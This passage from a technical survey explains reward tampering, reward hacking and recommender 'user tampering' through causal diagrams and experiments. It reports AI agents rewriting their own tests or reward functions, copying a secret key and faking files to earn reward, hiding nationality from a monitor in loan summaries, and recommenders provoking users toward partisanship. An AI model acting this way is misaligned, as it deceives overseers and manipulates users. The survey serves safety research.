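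The alternative is an agent that ignores later changes to its reward function. It plans as if its current function will guide all its future actions, so the diagram of its objective has no arrow from Θ₂ to A₂. No path then leads from Θ₂ to any reward it is optimizing, so it has no incentive to alter the function or defend it. In the grid, it sets off to collect rocks, crosses the user's square on the way, has its function corrected there, and ends up collecting diamonds. This works only because the user happens to be on its route, since an agent with no incentive to influence its reward function also has no incentive to seek a correction.

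This agent optimises for a future that may never happen, which may limit how we can train it. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally behave this way, ignoring later changes because it values each action as if the best actions will follow. Some variants of SARSA, a similar method that learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may take those changes into account.

### What the diagram has to leave out

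These conclusions depend on certain arrows being absent from the diagram. The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read it, the agent might gain by rewriting it to persuade them that it will cooperate. The function must also score only states. A function that rewarded the agent for having a particular future reward function would restore the path that the remedy removed.

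The assumption about the true reward parameters, Θ*, is easier to miss. The diagram has no arrow from Θ* to any state, so what the user really wants can affect the world only by changing the reward function and, through it, what the agent does. This would be false for a shopping assistant whose thrifty user both corrects its reward function in favour of cheap goods and cancels expensive orders. Thrift would then have arrows to both the reward function and the orders, so the corrections would help to predict the cancellations. An assistant that foresees changes to its reward function could gain by interfering with it just to see how the user reacts.

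An agent that ignores later changes doesn't need this assumption, because it plans as if it will never see the later parameters and so can't plan to learn from them. For other designs the assumption is hard to satisfy, because people, including a recommender's users, constantly act on their preferences.

### Learning the true reward function

Both versions of Schmidhuber's idea take the current reward function as given. A direct learning agent instead tries to maximise R(Sₜ; Θ*), the reward under the true parameters. It can't observe Θ*, so it starts with a probability distribution over its possible values and updates it using data from the user, such as instructions or demonstrations. In its diagram, each reward has an arrow from Θ*, which no action can affect, instead of one from a running reward function.

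The agent can still influence the data, but every path from the data to a reward passes through one of the agent's later actions, so the data can help the agent only by informing those actions. If the data are private, if the reward doesn't depend on them directly, and if Θ* doesn't otherwise affect the state, then the agent can learn only about Θ* from them. Its only remaining incentive to influence the data is to make them more informative about what the user wants. In the grid, an agent that trusts the user goes straight to the user's square and then collects diamonds.

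Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent with an incentive to learn what a user wants could interrogate the user by force to find out. The designer also has to specify how the data relate to Θ*, because the agent never sees Θ* and so can't learn the relationship from experience. If the designer assumes that users act more or less rationally, the agent will misread data that it has itself corrupted, or dismiss a genuine correction as noise.

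Counterfactual reward learning avoids having to specify that relation. The designer chooses a safe policy, for example "go to the user and stay there". The agent works out what its reward function would have become under that policy and uses that function to score the actual states. This is another nested counterfactual, in which the states come from one course of action and the reward function from another. The diagram has no direct arrow from the actual reward function to the rewards, so the agent gains nothing by rewriting the actual function. In the grid, an agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the safe policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

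For this to work, the process by which the user corrects the function has to be learnable and work the same way in the actual and the imagined world. The agent may also ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the safe policy. Both kinds of learning can take a lot of computation, but they let the agent plan for several reward functions it might turn out to have, which may make it more careful about side effects. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, so the agent learns the reward function but ignores any future changes to the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can switch it off without resistance.

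Each of these designs stops the agent from counting what it gains along one path and leaves the other paths unchanged. Path-specific objectives generalize this idea.

None of these methods stops an agent from gaining reward by manipulating the inputs to its reward function. It can leave the function unchanged and still hold a picture of diamonds in front of the camera. Everitt and colleagues discuss Bill Hibbard's proposal to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that put up the picture knows the diamonds are fake, so the picture should not raise its reward. For this to work, the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and the agent's observations have to reveal, at least sometimes, whether it has done the task. The agent must also have no incentive to change the model that forms its beliefs, which brings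 back the choice between foreseeing later changes and ignoring them.

### Decoupled approval

The designs so far are mostly principles for an ideal planner. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned a related idea into algorithms that can train neural networks. A supervisor rates how good an action is, taking its long-term consequences into account, and the agent maximises only the rating of its current action. This objective is myopic (γ = 0), so it gives the agent no reason to set up an opportunity to tamper later.

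An action can still corrupt its own rating. The supervisor could prevent this by rating each action before the agent takes it, but then the agent has to wait for every rating. Uesato and colleagues instead draw two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one, and the supervisor rates the other.

Suppose an agent can either work, which the supervisor rates at 1, or press a button, which the supervisor rates at 0 but which adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives. With ordinary approval, pressing the button brings a rating of 10 and working brings 1, so the agent learns to press it. With decoupled approval, if the agent presses the button half the time, the button adds 5 on average to the rating of either action. Working then averages 6 and pressing averages 5, so the agent learns to work.

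The same argument works for policy gradients, a method that changes the policy in proportion to the rating. Let k be the action that the supervisor rates, δ(k) its honest rating and c the corruption. The average update is

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k)].

We can split off the last term because c depends on the action taken, which is independent of k. That term is zero, since the average of ∇log π(k) under the policy is always zero. So corruption makes the updates noisier but doesn't bias them.

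The proof requires the corruption to add the same amount whichever action the supervisor is rating. Uesato and colleagues accept that this is often false, for example when an action persuades the supervisor to approve of that same action.

The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks records each rating or reward, and the agent can push the blocks. The agent's task is to collect small apples worth 1 each and then open a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. An episode counts as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differs from the true feedback by more than 10.

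| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

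The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% is probably the rate at which agents knock into them by accident. The best decoupled agent does no worse. Most of the improvement comes from replacing long-term reward with myopic approval, and decoupling adds less. Agents with ordinary approval tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but didn't go looking for them.

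The detector missed no tampering by an agent trained without it, but an agent trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

These results make approval look better than it would usually be with a human supervisor, because the approval came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards and was far better informed than a person would usually be. The table also averages over only two training runs per agent.

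### Myopic optimisation with far-sighted approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", applied myopic approval to language models. As in the earlier work, the agent maximises its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. MONA drops the separate rated action, but the overseer's judgement must not depend on what actually happens afterwards.

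The MONA paper uses a CID to show how its method changes the agent's incentives. In ordinary reinforcement learning, paths lead from an action through every later state to every later reward, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on all of those states and rewards. With MONA, the later rewards are no longer utility nodes, and only the state and rewards of the current step can have the incentive. An agent could therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, but not by using that action to set up a later trick.

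In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they were thorough. After about 500 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, each test used an already sorted list, and the agent's code returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It scored lower on its own tests than the ordinary agent did on its own, but higher on a separate set that neither agent saw.

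Another experiment had the model summarise a loan application and then accept or reject it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer and their finances predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher than this without alerting the monitor, by writing more negative summaries for applicants of one nationality. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and the swap did not affect its score.

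In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, which rewarded the ordinary agent for mentioning nationality, and the agent still used the hidden code. The monitor therefore may not have taught the agent to hide what it was doing. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training.

The last environment in the MONA paper is a grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera with one box can get reward for both. This is a simple case of input tampering. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera, but MONA agents didn't. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced this contrast using the public code.

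For MONA to work, the overseer has to judge an action by predicting its outcome, without observing it. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval of a loan summary on the decision that a fixed copy of the model then made from it, the agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary. Using the observed decision restored the path from outcome to reward that MONA removes.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing code that stores the expected answers to the tests. It also prevents an agent from learning good strategies whose value its overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that experts first took for a blunder. Because MONA blocks such strategies, they don't recommend it for current systems and advise developers to monitor for cheating instead.

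### Language-model agents that game their reward

Like the experiments above, most of the evidence about recent language models comes from giving agents something to exploit and checking whether they exploit it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence on reward hacking, a broad term for getting high reward in unintended ways, as a consistent but weak positive signal from two studies.

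Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game. Some of the models went on to rewrite their own reward function without being trained to. They did so in fewer than 1% of attempts, but further training against gaming didn't eliminate the behaviour. The review's main reservation is that such a series of tasks may never arise in normal training. Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) found reasoning models gaming the specification of their task, though the review questions the study's prompts and notes that it tried few variations.

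*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studies a model that has permission to edit the program that tests its code. During training, the model learned to replace the tests with print statements that always pass, which is reward function tampering in the strict sense. The paper doesn't claim that real coding systems are set up this way, and it notes that denying the model access to the tests is easier than retraining it.

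Developers have also found cases they didn't plan. *Tmax* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to carry out tasks on a computer's command line. A light check of its work on a standard benchmark found two clear cases of reward hacking. Asked to break a cipher, the model imported the secret key from the cipher's own code, called this "cheating" in its reasoning, and submitted the answer anyway. In the other case, it accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process, created placeholder files with the same names, and wrote the results by hand. Copying the key is gaming, since it leaves the reward function and its inputs alone. Faking the documents comes closer to input tampering. Two cases from a light check aren't enough to estimate how common either is, but they show that a model can recognise that it hasn't done the task and still pursue the reward.

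The arrow from Θ₁ to Θ₂, which makes a change to the reward function persist, matters more for agents that improve themselves. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) studies systems that edit their own harness, the code that connects a language model to its tools and runs its tasks. Each version inherits the previous version's edits. If an edit weakens a check, every later version works under the weaker check and can weaken it further. An audit that looks only for cheating on individual tasks can therefore miss the edit that made the cheating possible.

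## Which recommender objectives reward changing the user's preferences?

A recommender that maximises clicks can have a reward function that adds 1 for every click. It may be able to get more reward without tampering with that function, by changing the user so that they click more. Whether it gains by doing so depends on what the reward function counts and when. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) drew the causal influence diagram for a recommender that collects clicks over many steps, and they called this behaviour "user tampering".

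### The hidden variable

At each step t, the recommender observes a state Sₜ, takes an action Aₜ (one post or a bundle of posts) and receives a reward Rₜ. The state is a record of how the user has responded. For example, it might hold the number of clicks on each category of article over the last hour, the last six hours and the last day. When the user responds again, the record becomes Sₜ₊₁, and comparing the two records gives the reward.

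A diagram with only these nodes, in which the next record depends on the current record and the action, would miss differences between users whose records are identical. Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate this with two students, Alice and Bob, who have just joined a media platform. It has shown both of them the same three articles about student politics, and both have clicked on all three. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Alice is therefore more likely to click on an article about federal politics, but the diagram gives them both the same chance because their records are identical.

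Alice's interest in politics needs its own node because it carries over from one article to the next, and what she reads may change it. The noise terms can't represent it, since they are independent of one another and no action can affect them.

Kasirzadeh and Evans add such a node at every step for the user's preferences. They write it as θ, but we use Pₜ to avoid confusion with the reward parameters Θ of the last section. An arrow runs from Pₜ to Sₜ₊₁ because preferences affect what the user clicks on, and another runs from Pₜ to Pₜ₊₁ because preferences persist. A third runs from Aₜ to Pₜ₊₁ because what people read may change what interests them. No information link runs from Pₜ to any decision, because the recommender sees only the record.

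The example of Alice and Bob is a good argument for the arrow from preferences to clicks, but it provides no evidence for the arrow from recommendations to preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans include the second arrow because it is intuitively plausible, and they don't model how recommendations change preferences.

With all the arrows in place, the first recommendation can earn reward along either of these paths:

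A₁ → S₂ → R₁

A₁ → P₂ → S₃ → R₂

On the upper path, the user clicks on the first post. On the lower path, the first post changes the user's preferences and so how they respond to the second post. Kasirzadeh and Evans regard every path that runs only through recorded behaviour as safe, because the recommender is meant to get good responses. The lower path runs from a decision through the user's preferences to a utility node, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on those preferences. The recommender doesn't need to observe them, since trial and error can be enough to find the posts that increase its reward.

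### When tampering is learnable and when a policy exploits it

A path in a causal influence diagram only shows that an incentive is possible, so Kasirzadeh and Evans add two stricter definitions. User tampering is *learnable* for a recommender if and only if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's preferences at some step. Following Everitt and colleagues, they say an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward.

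"Learnable" is a slightly misleading word for this, because the definition describes the objective and the environment and doesn't mention any learning algorithm. Krueger and colleagues' notion of an incentive that is present is similar in this respect.

The other definition is about what a trained system does. A policy *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one state, its recommendation differs from that of a policy trained by the same learning process in a world where recommendations have no effect on later preferences.

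In a simulator, researchers can create the imaginary world by switching off the effect of posts on preferences. They can't do this with real users, so they would have to estimate what the other policy would have done. Two training runs can also produce different policies by chance, and the difference would count as exploitation under the definition unless researchers compare averages over many runs.

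### Is user tampering a form of reward tampering?

Stuart Russell has hypothesised that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to get more likes. If that is true, and if the intended task is to serve useful content, Everitt and colleagues would count it as present-day systems tampering with their reward process.

Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree, arguing that a recommender's reward function is a fixed rule for turning recorded clicks into numbers, which the recommender does not change. The user is part of the environment, so a change in the user's preferences changes the environment's dynamics: the same post now leads to a different next state. They call this "transition tampering", after the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state.

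This distinction affects which remedies work. Schmidhuber's remedy was to score future states with the agent's current reward function. A click-counting recommender's reward function doesn't change over time, so this remedy has no effect, and the recommender can still increase its reward by changing the user's preferences.

Kasirzadeh and Evans focus on the assumption that the user's true preferences have no direct effect on the state. The remedies all rely on it, whether the agent foresees changes to its reward function, learns the true reward function, or uses a counterfactual one. In a recommender, the state is a record of the user's behaviour, so preferences affect it at every step. Deleting the record would satisfy the assumption, but then the recommender couldn't learn which recommendations succeed.

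An agent that ignores later changes doesn't need this assumption. A recommender could imitate such an agent by scoring posts with a fixed model of the user's preferences instead of the user's actual clicks, but this approach needs a good model and a way to keep it up to date.

The argument works well for clicks, but it is weaker when users' ratings define the reward. Suppose a service asks users to rate each post from 1 to 5 and uses the rating as the reward. A calm user gives an outraged post a 2, and an angry user gives it a 5. We could treat the reward function as a rule that copies whatever number the user enters. The function then never changes, and the user's anger is part of the environment. We could also treat the user's judgement as the reward function, with anger as one of its parameters. Under this second interpretation, the path from the first post through anger to the next rating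 has the same form as the path for reward function tampering, A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂.

Both descriptions give every policy the same expected reward, so the recommender has the same incentive to make users angry under either. Whether making them angry counts as reward function tampering depends on what we call the reward function, as with the parameter squares in the grid of rocks and diamonds.

Researchers have described a person's changing state of mind both as a changing reward function and as part of the environment's state. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use the first description. They include beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, since all of these affect how people evaluate things. They note that the second description would allow a single reward function but wouldn't settle which of the person's evaluations ought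 to count.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's conclusion that the remedies fail still holds, but for a different reason. If users only rate posts, we can treat the ratings as data about their preferences and keep the ratings out of the state. The assumption that preferences don't affect the state might then be true. But an agent that learns the true reward function needs that function to be one it can't change, and a recommender can change its users' preferences. If it tries to satisfy whatever preferences the user has at each step, it can still gain by changing them.

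A designer could always judge recommendations by the preferences the user held at one moment, such as before the first recommendation. The designer would have to justify that choice, because people sometimes have good reasons to change their minds. Carroll and colleagues describe a user with health problems who tells an AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order fast food anyway. Somebody has to decide which version of the user the reward function should represent before it can determine which request the assistant should follow.

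### Comparing the objectives

We can quickly compare objectives with the path test, which checks whether a recommendation can affect the measured outcome by first changing the user's preferences. Where the last column says "path test", we reached the verdict by applying Everitt and colleagues' theorem to an objective that none of these papers draws a diagram for.

| What the objective counts | Path through changed preferences | Does the graph allow an incentive? | Basis |
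|---|---|---|---|
| The click on the current post, if preferences change only afterwards | None | No | Path test |
| Clicks on a series of posts chosen together | Posts → opinion → clicks | Yes | Everitt and colleagues |
| Total clicks over many steps | Post → preferences → later clicks | Yes | Kasirzadeh and Evans |
| Total watch time | Post → preferences → time spent on later posts | Yes | Path test, on a variant of the diagram by Kasirzadeh and Evans |
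| Return visits | Posts → preferences → decision to come back | Yes | Path test |
| A satisfaction survey at a later date | Posts → preferences → answers | Yes | Path test; Carroll and colleagues analyse a similar objective |

Each row covers a single recommendation, with the policies for any later ones held fixed. A "yes" means only that the graph doesn't rule out the incentive.

Kasirzadeh and Evans provide most of the diagram for watch time. They consider a recommender whose reward depends on responses that the state doesn't record, such as how long a user spends on an article after clicking. Users with identical records will differ in these responses too, so Kasirzadeh and Evans add another hidden variable to account for the difference, and recommendations can affect that variable as well. The path from recommendation to reward no longer has to pass through the recorded state, because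 changed preferences affect the response that determines the reward.

Rewarding return visits can also create an incentive to change the user's preferences, though less obviously. A recommender could choose one set of posts and receive a single reward if the user comes back a week later. This objective is formally myopic because only one reward counts for each decision. But the posts have a week to change the user's preferences before the service measures the reward, so there is still a causal path from the posts through preferences to the reward. Setting the discount factor γ to 0 therefore doesn't remove the incentive if the service measures each decision's reward after a delay.

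The same applies to surveys. They ask users what they think instead of tracking what they click on, but the recommender may have changed what users think by the time they answer. The closest objective in Carroll and colleagues' comparison is "final reward", which scores everything the system did by the person's preferences at the end.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate final reward with another user named Bob, whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist. He values being shown conspiracy content at −100 before the change and at 100 afterwards. If the recommender has to satisfy only the later Bob, a single recommendation is enough to make the change worthwhile, because his earlier preferences don't count. They conclude that final reward gives a system even more freedom to influence people than adding up their reactions as they occur.

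A real survey may be less vulnerable than this. Someone who remembers having had different views might resent the change and say so. We would represent this in the diagram by adding an arrow from the user's original preferences to the survey answer. The path through the changed preferences would remain, but the change might now lower the score instead of raising it.

The test generally can't distinguish harmful changes from good ones. An online course recommender rewarded for return visits may gain by making students more interested in mathematics. Its diagram would have the same path as one for a news feed that makes its readers angrier.

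### Where one step ends and the next begins

Two rows of the table seem to conflict because their diagrams place the preference change at different times. When the objective counts only immediate clicks, the many-step diagram has no path through preferences, but the one-step diagram in *Agent Incentives* does.

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram, the first post affects the user's preferences, P₂, but these have no effect until the user responds to the second post. A myopic recommender counts only R₁ when it chooses the first post, and no path leads from P₂ to R₁. Its choice may still change the user's preferences, but only as a side effect.

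In Everitt and colleagues' one-step diagram, the recommender chooses a whole series of posts at once. The series affects the user's opinion, and both affect the clicks. Early posts can therefore change how the user responds to later ones, and all the clicks count toward the same reward. If we split the series into separate decisions, the path through the user's opinion runs from an early decision to a later reward, as it does in Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram.

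In the news feed example, provocative posts earn more clicks than neutral ones only because they change a mild user's opinion before the click. If the user clicked before their opinion changed, neutral posts would earn more clicks (0.40 versus 0.30), and a myopic recommender would show those.

So whether a myopic objective is safe depends on how much happens within one step. A feed that picks a single post and counts the click a second later may come close to the many-step diagram, but one that picks fifty posts for a session and counts the session's clicks doesn't. Even a single post could be a problem if its headline makes the user angry before they decide whether to click.

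Carroll and colleagues also warn that it can be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Suppose engineers train several models to predict the next click and then keep whichever one brings the most users back a month later. Each model has a myopic objective, but the selection process rewards return visits.

### How far ahead the recommender looks

If the objective counts later clicks, the path exists however little weight those clicks have. Whether the recommender gains from using it depends on the numbers. The numbers below are invented, but the mechanism comes from Kasirzadeh and Evans, whose simulated users become more partisan when they see posts from the other side.

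A user clicks on politically aligned posts with probability 0.4 and on an opposing post with probability 0.1. After seeing one opposing post, the user becomes more partisan and clicks on aligned posts with probability 0.7 from then on. Further opposing posts have no extra effect. The recommender can show only aligned posts, or it can show one opposing post and then only aligned posts.

| Number of posts | Expected clicks, always aligned | Expected clicks, provoking once at the start |
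|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 6.4 |

Provoking the user reduces clicks by 0.3 on the first post and increases them by 0.3 on each later post. It therefore lowers total clicks if there is one post, leaves them unchanged if there are two, and raises them if there are three or more.

If the posts never end and later clicks count for less, provocation wins when

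0.1 + 0.7γ/(1 − γ) > 0.4/(1 − γ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 0.1 + 0.6γ > 0.4, so γ > 0.5. The music recommender mentioned earlier used γ = 0.9. With that value, provoking this user would be worth 6.4 discounted clicks, compared with 4.0 for always showing aligned posts.

More generally, if provocation loses c clicks now and gains g on each later post, it increases total discounted clicks when γ > c/(c + g). A weaker effect requires a recommender that discounts later clicks less. If the opposing post raised later clicks only from 0.4 to 0.45, the threshold would be about 0.86. An effect that wears off also raises the threshold. If half of the remaining increase disappeared with each post, provoking once would increase the total only when γ is above 0.67.

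At γ = 0.9, the incentive remains under either of these changes alone. It would also remain if the opposing post permanently drove away a third of users, since provocation would still earn 0.1 + (2/3) × 6.3 = 4.3, compared with 4.0.

The example also shows how Kasirzadeh and Evans's two definitions differ. More partisan preferences increase later clicks, so they increase the recommender's reward whenever γ is above 0. On a literal reading, this makes user tampering learnable, because the definition of an instrumental goal doesn't account for the reward given up to bring the change about. But when γ is between 0 and 0.5, that loss is larger than the gain, so an optimal recommender shows the same aligned posts it would show if preferences were fixed. It exploits user tampering only when γ is above 0.5.

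Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about long horizons. They consider a person with two possible sets of preferences, where a particular action always causes a switch from the first to the second and nothing can reverse it. If the average reward per step is higher after the switch than the best average without it, every optimal policy causes the switch when the horizon is long enough. This holds for any initial loss, because a permanent gain eventually outweighs it. In the example, the average is 0.7 after the switch and 0.4 without it, so even if provoking the user lost 30 clicks, a hundred further posts would make up for the loss.

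Their conspiracy example follows the same pattern when the recommender adds up Bob's reactions as they occur. The first recommendation lowers the total by 100, each later one raises it by 100, and influencing Bob becomes worthwhile at the third step.

A short horizon rules out some manipulative plans, since a system that looks ahead three steps can't learn a manipulation that takes ten. But it can also leave the long-term harm of an action out of the objective, so shorter horizons aren't always safer. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which a myopic recommender shows because it gets a click now and the objective doesn't include users' reduced trust in later recommendations. They report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

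Carroll and colleagues say that the myopic recommender has an incentive to influence users here, although the path test finds none on trust. Under their broader definition, an incentive exists if every optimal policy makes preferences develop differently than a policy of doing nothing would. This includes side effects, as Carey's impact incentive does. It also requires us to define doing nothing for a feed that has to show something.

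We can add clickbait to the example. Suppose the user clicks on a clickbait post with probability 0.6 but then loses trust and clicks on every later post with probability 0.1. Showing it pays when

0.6 + 0.1γ/(1 − γ) > 0.4/(1 − γ),

which means γ < 0.4. Below 0.4, the recommender shows clickbait. Above 0.5, it provokes the user. Only between these values does it show ordinary aligned posts.

In that range, the recommender avoids clickbait because clickbait would reduce the user's trust and therefore later clicks. If its posts couldn't affect trust, it would show the clickbait. So if we count trust among the user's hidden preferences, this recommender meets the definition of exploiting user tampering, even though it preserves the user's trust. The definition tests whether influence on the user affects the policy, but not whether the user is worse off.

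The safe range of γ also depends on the numbers. If clickbait reduced later clicks only to 0.3, showing it would beat always showing aligned posts for any γ below 0.67. Provocation would still beat aligned posts for any γ above 0.5, so no discount factor would remove both incentives.

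## Do recommenders learn to change preferences in simulations?

A path through a user's preferences in a causal influence diagram shows that a recommender might gain by changing them, but not that a learning algorithm that sees only clicks would learn how to do so. Researchers can test whether it would with simulated users, whose preferences they can define and track.

### A recommender that learns to provoke

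Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a platform with left-wing, centrist and right-wing posts. Each episode consists of 30 recommendations to one user. The recommender trained on five users, who had these chances of clicking on each kind of post:

| User | Left-wing | Centrist | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
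| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The recommender receives a reward of 1 for each click, and its discount factor is γ = 0.999, so later clicks count almost as much as immediate ones. It observes how many posts of each kind it has shown and how many of those the user clicked on, but not the click probabilities.

Right-wing posts make a left-wing user more partisan. Each time the user sees one, the simulator multiplies their chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor between 1.01 and 1.10, up to a limit of 0.75. Left-wing posts do the same to right-wing users, and the centrist user never changes. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the limit arbitrarily, to stop users from clicking on every post they agreed with. (The formal definition in their appendix requires only that the factor average more than 1, and it sets the limit at 1.)

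Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value estimate for each combination of observed counts and next post. They wanted a method that provably converges to the best policy. A large platform would use a neural network, but a network might settle on a harmless policy even if a manipulative one earned more. But the convergence proof for Q-learning assumes that the learner observes everything that affects what happens next, and this recommender can't observe the click probabilities.

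After training, the recommender ran for 10,000 episodes with each user. With left-wing users, it spent about the first quarter of the episode testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist posts. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing posts, even though these users rarely clicked on them. It then showed mostly left-wing posts, which the users now clicked on more often. Right-wing users got the reverse treatment.

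This timing makes sense. For the strong left user, showing a right-wing post at the start loses 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 clicks. On average it adds 0.4 × 0.055 = 0.022 to the click rate on every later left-wing post, so at least 14 of those have to follow to make up the loss. After seven provocations, the click rate has risen to about 0.58, and making up the loss from one more would take about 15 left-wing posts. With 30 posts in total, the recommender should stop provoking about halfway through, as this one did.

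The centrist user saw posts of each kind roughly in proportion to their initial preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this to mean that the recommender had learned it couldn't change this user's preferences. The mix also suggests that the policy wasn't quite optimal, since the best policy would show only centrist posts once it had identified the user as centrist.

The same three phases appeared with four users who weren't included in the recommender's training. Two had more extreme preferences, and the other two disliked centrist posts. Retraining also produced roughly the same policy each time, so the pattern probably isn't specific to one training run.

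A much simpler policy earned about as many clicks. It showed random posts for the first third of the episode and then stuck to whichever kind had the highest click rate so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the learner kept converging on provocation even though a less harmful policy would have done nearly as well. But the result also means that provocation brought the recommender little extra reward. Even a recommender given the user's type from the start could earn only about 14.6 clicks from the strong left user, by showing ten right-wing posts and then twenty left-wing ones, compared with 12 for showing only left-wing posts.

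The simple policy is also a flawed comparison, because its ten random posts include about three from the opposing side. These accidentally raise the strong left user's click rate to about 0.48. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploiting user tampering instead requires comparison with a policy trained in a world where posts don't affect preferences. The centrist user comes closest to that world, and the recommender did not provoke them.

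### How a myopic learner can regain the incentive

This recommender planned ahead by design, and setting γ to 0 would seem to prevent it from provoking users. Krueger and colleagues tested whether such a myopic objective stops a learner from pursuing later gains. They studied auto-induced distributional shift, their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. A recommender can cause it by changing what its users like or who its users are. The shift can be desirable, as when a collision alarm leads drivers to have fewer near misses.

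One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays each round against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round and makes the next round worth 1 less. An agent that always defects averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperating resembles provoking a user, since the agent gives up reward now to improve its future situation. Agents with γ = 0 are supposed to defect, and an agent fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

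Agents trained by an ordinary policy-gradient method with γ = 0 almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents in large populations often failed, although each agent's own objective was still fully myopic. Population-based training selects agents by performance, and agents that have been cooperating with their future selves perform better.

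The outer loop favoured cooperation even when it evaluated agents on only one round at a time. An agent that switches to defecting earns 0.5 once, then gets −0.5 in each later round because it is playing against its own earlier defection. Agents that keep cooperating earn 0, so they soon outrank it and the outer loop copies them. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer policy-gradient loop, the agents failed only if that loop added up rewards over more than one round.

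Q-learning could fail without any outer loop. With γ = 0, 10 of 30 runs ended in mostly cooperative behaviour. The learner estimates an action's value by averaging the rewards that followed it. Because it tends to repeat its last action, most of its rewards for cooperating come after cooperation and are 0, while most of its rewards for defecting come after defection and are −0.5. This makes cooperation look better than it is in any single round. The failures occurred only with a contrived start, in which the learner had a made-up memory of defecting and the first round followed cooperation. Without that start, it always learned to defect.

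A second test used prediction instead of rewards. The learner predicted two random numbers that both averaged 0, so its best guess for each was 0. But if it guessed more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became easier to predict in the next round. Learners almost never exploited this under ordinary training but often did under population-based training.

This matters for recommenders because companies also select among models. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a company keeps whichever click predictor brings the most users back, which is an outer loop of this kind.

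Krueger and colleagues built a simulated news service to see whether the same thing happens there. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. A neural network predicts which article the current user will click on, and its prediction determines the article in the top position. If a user of type x sees an article of type y there, the simulator makes two changes:

loyalty of x ← loyalty of x + 0.03 × (interest of x in y)

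interest of x in y ← interest of x in y + 0.003

It then rescales that user type's interests to keep their overall size constant. More loyal types visit more often, so users who like what the service shows gradually make up more of its audience. The second rule represents the "illusory truth effect", the finding that people are more likely to believe a claim they have already seen.

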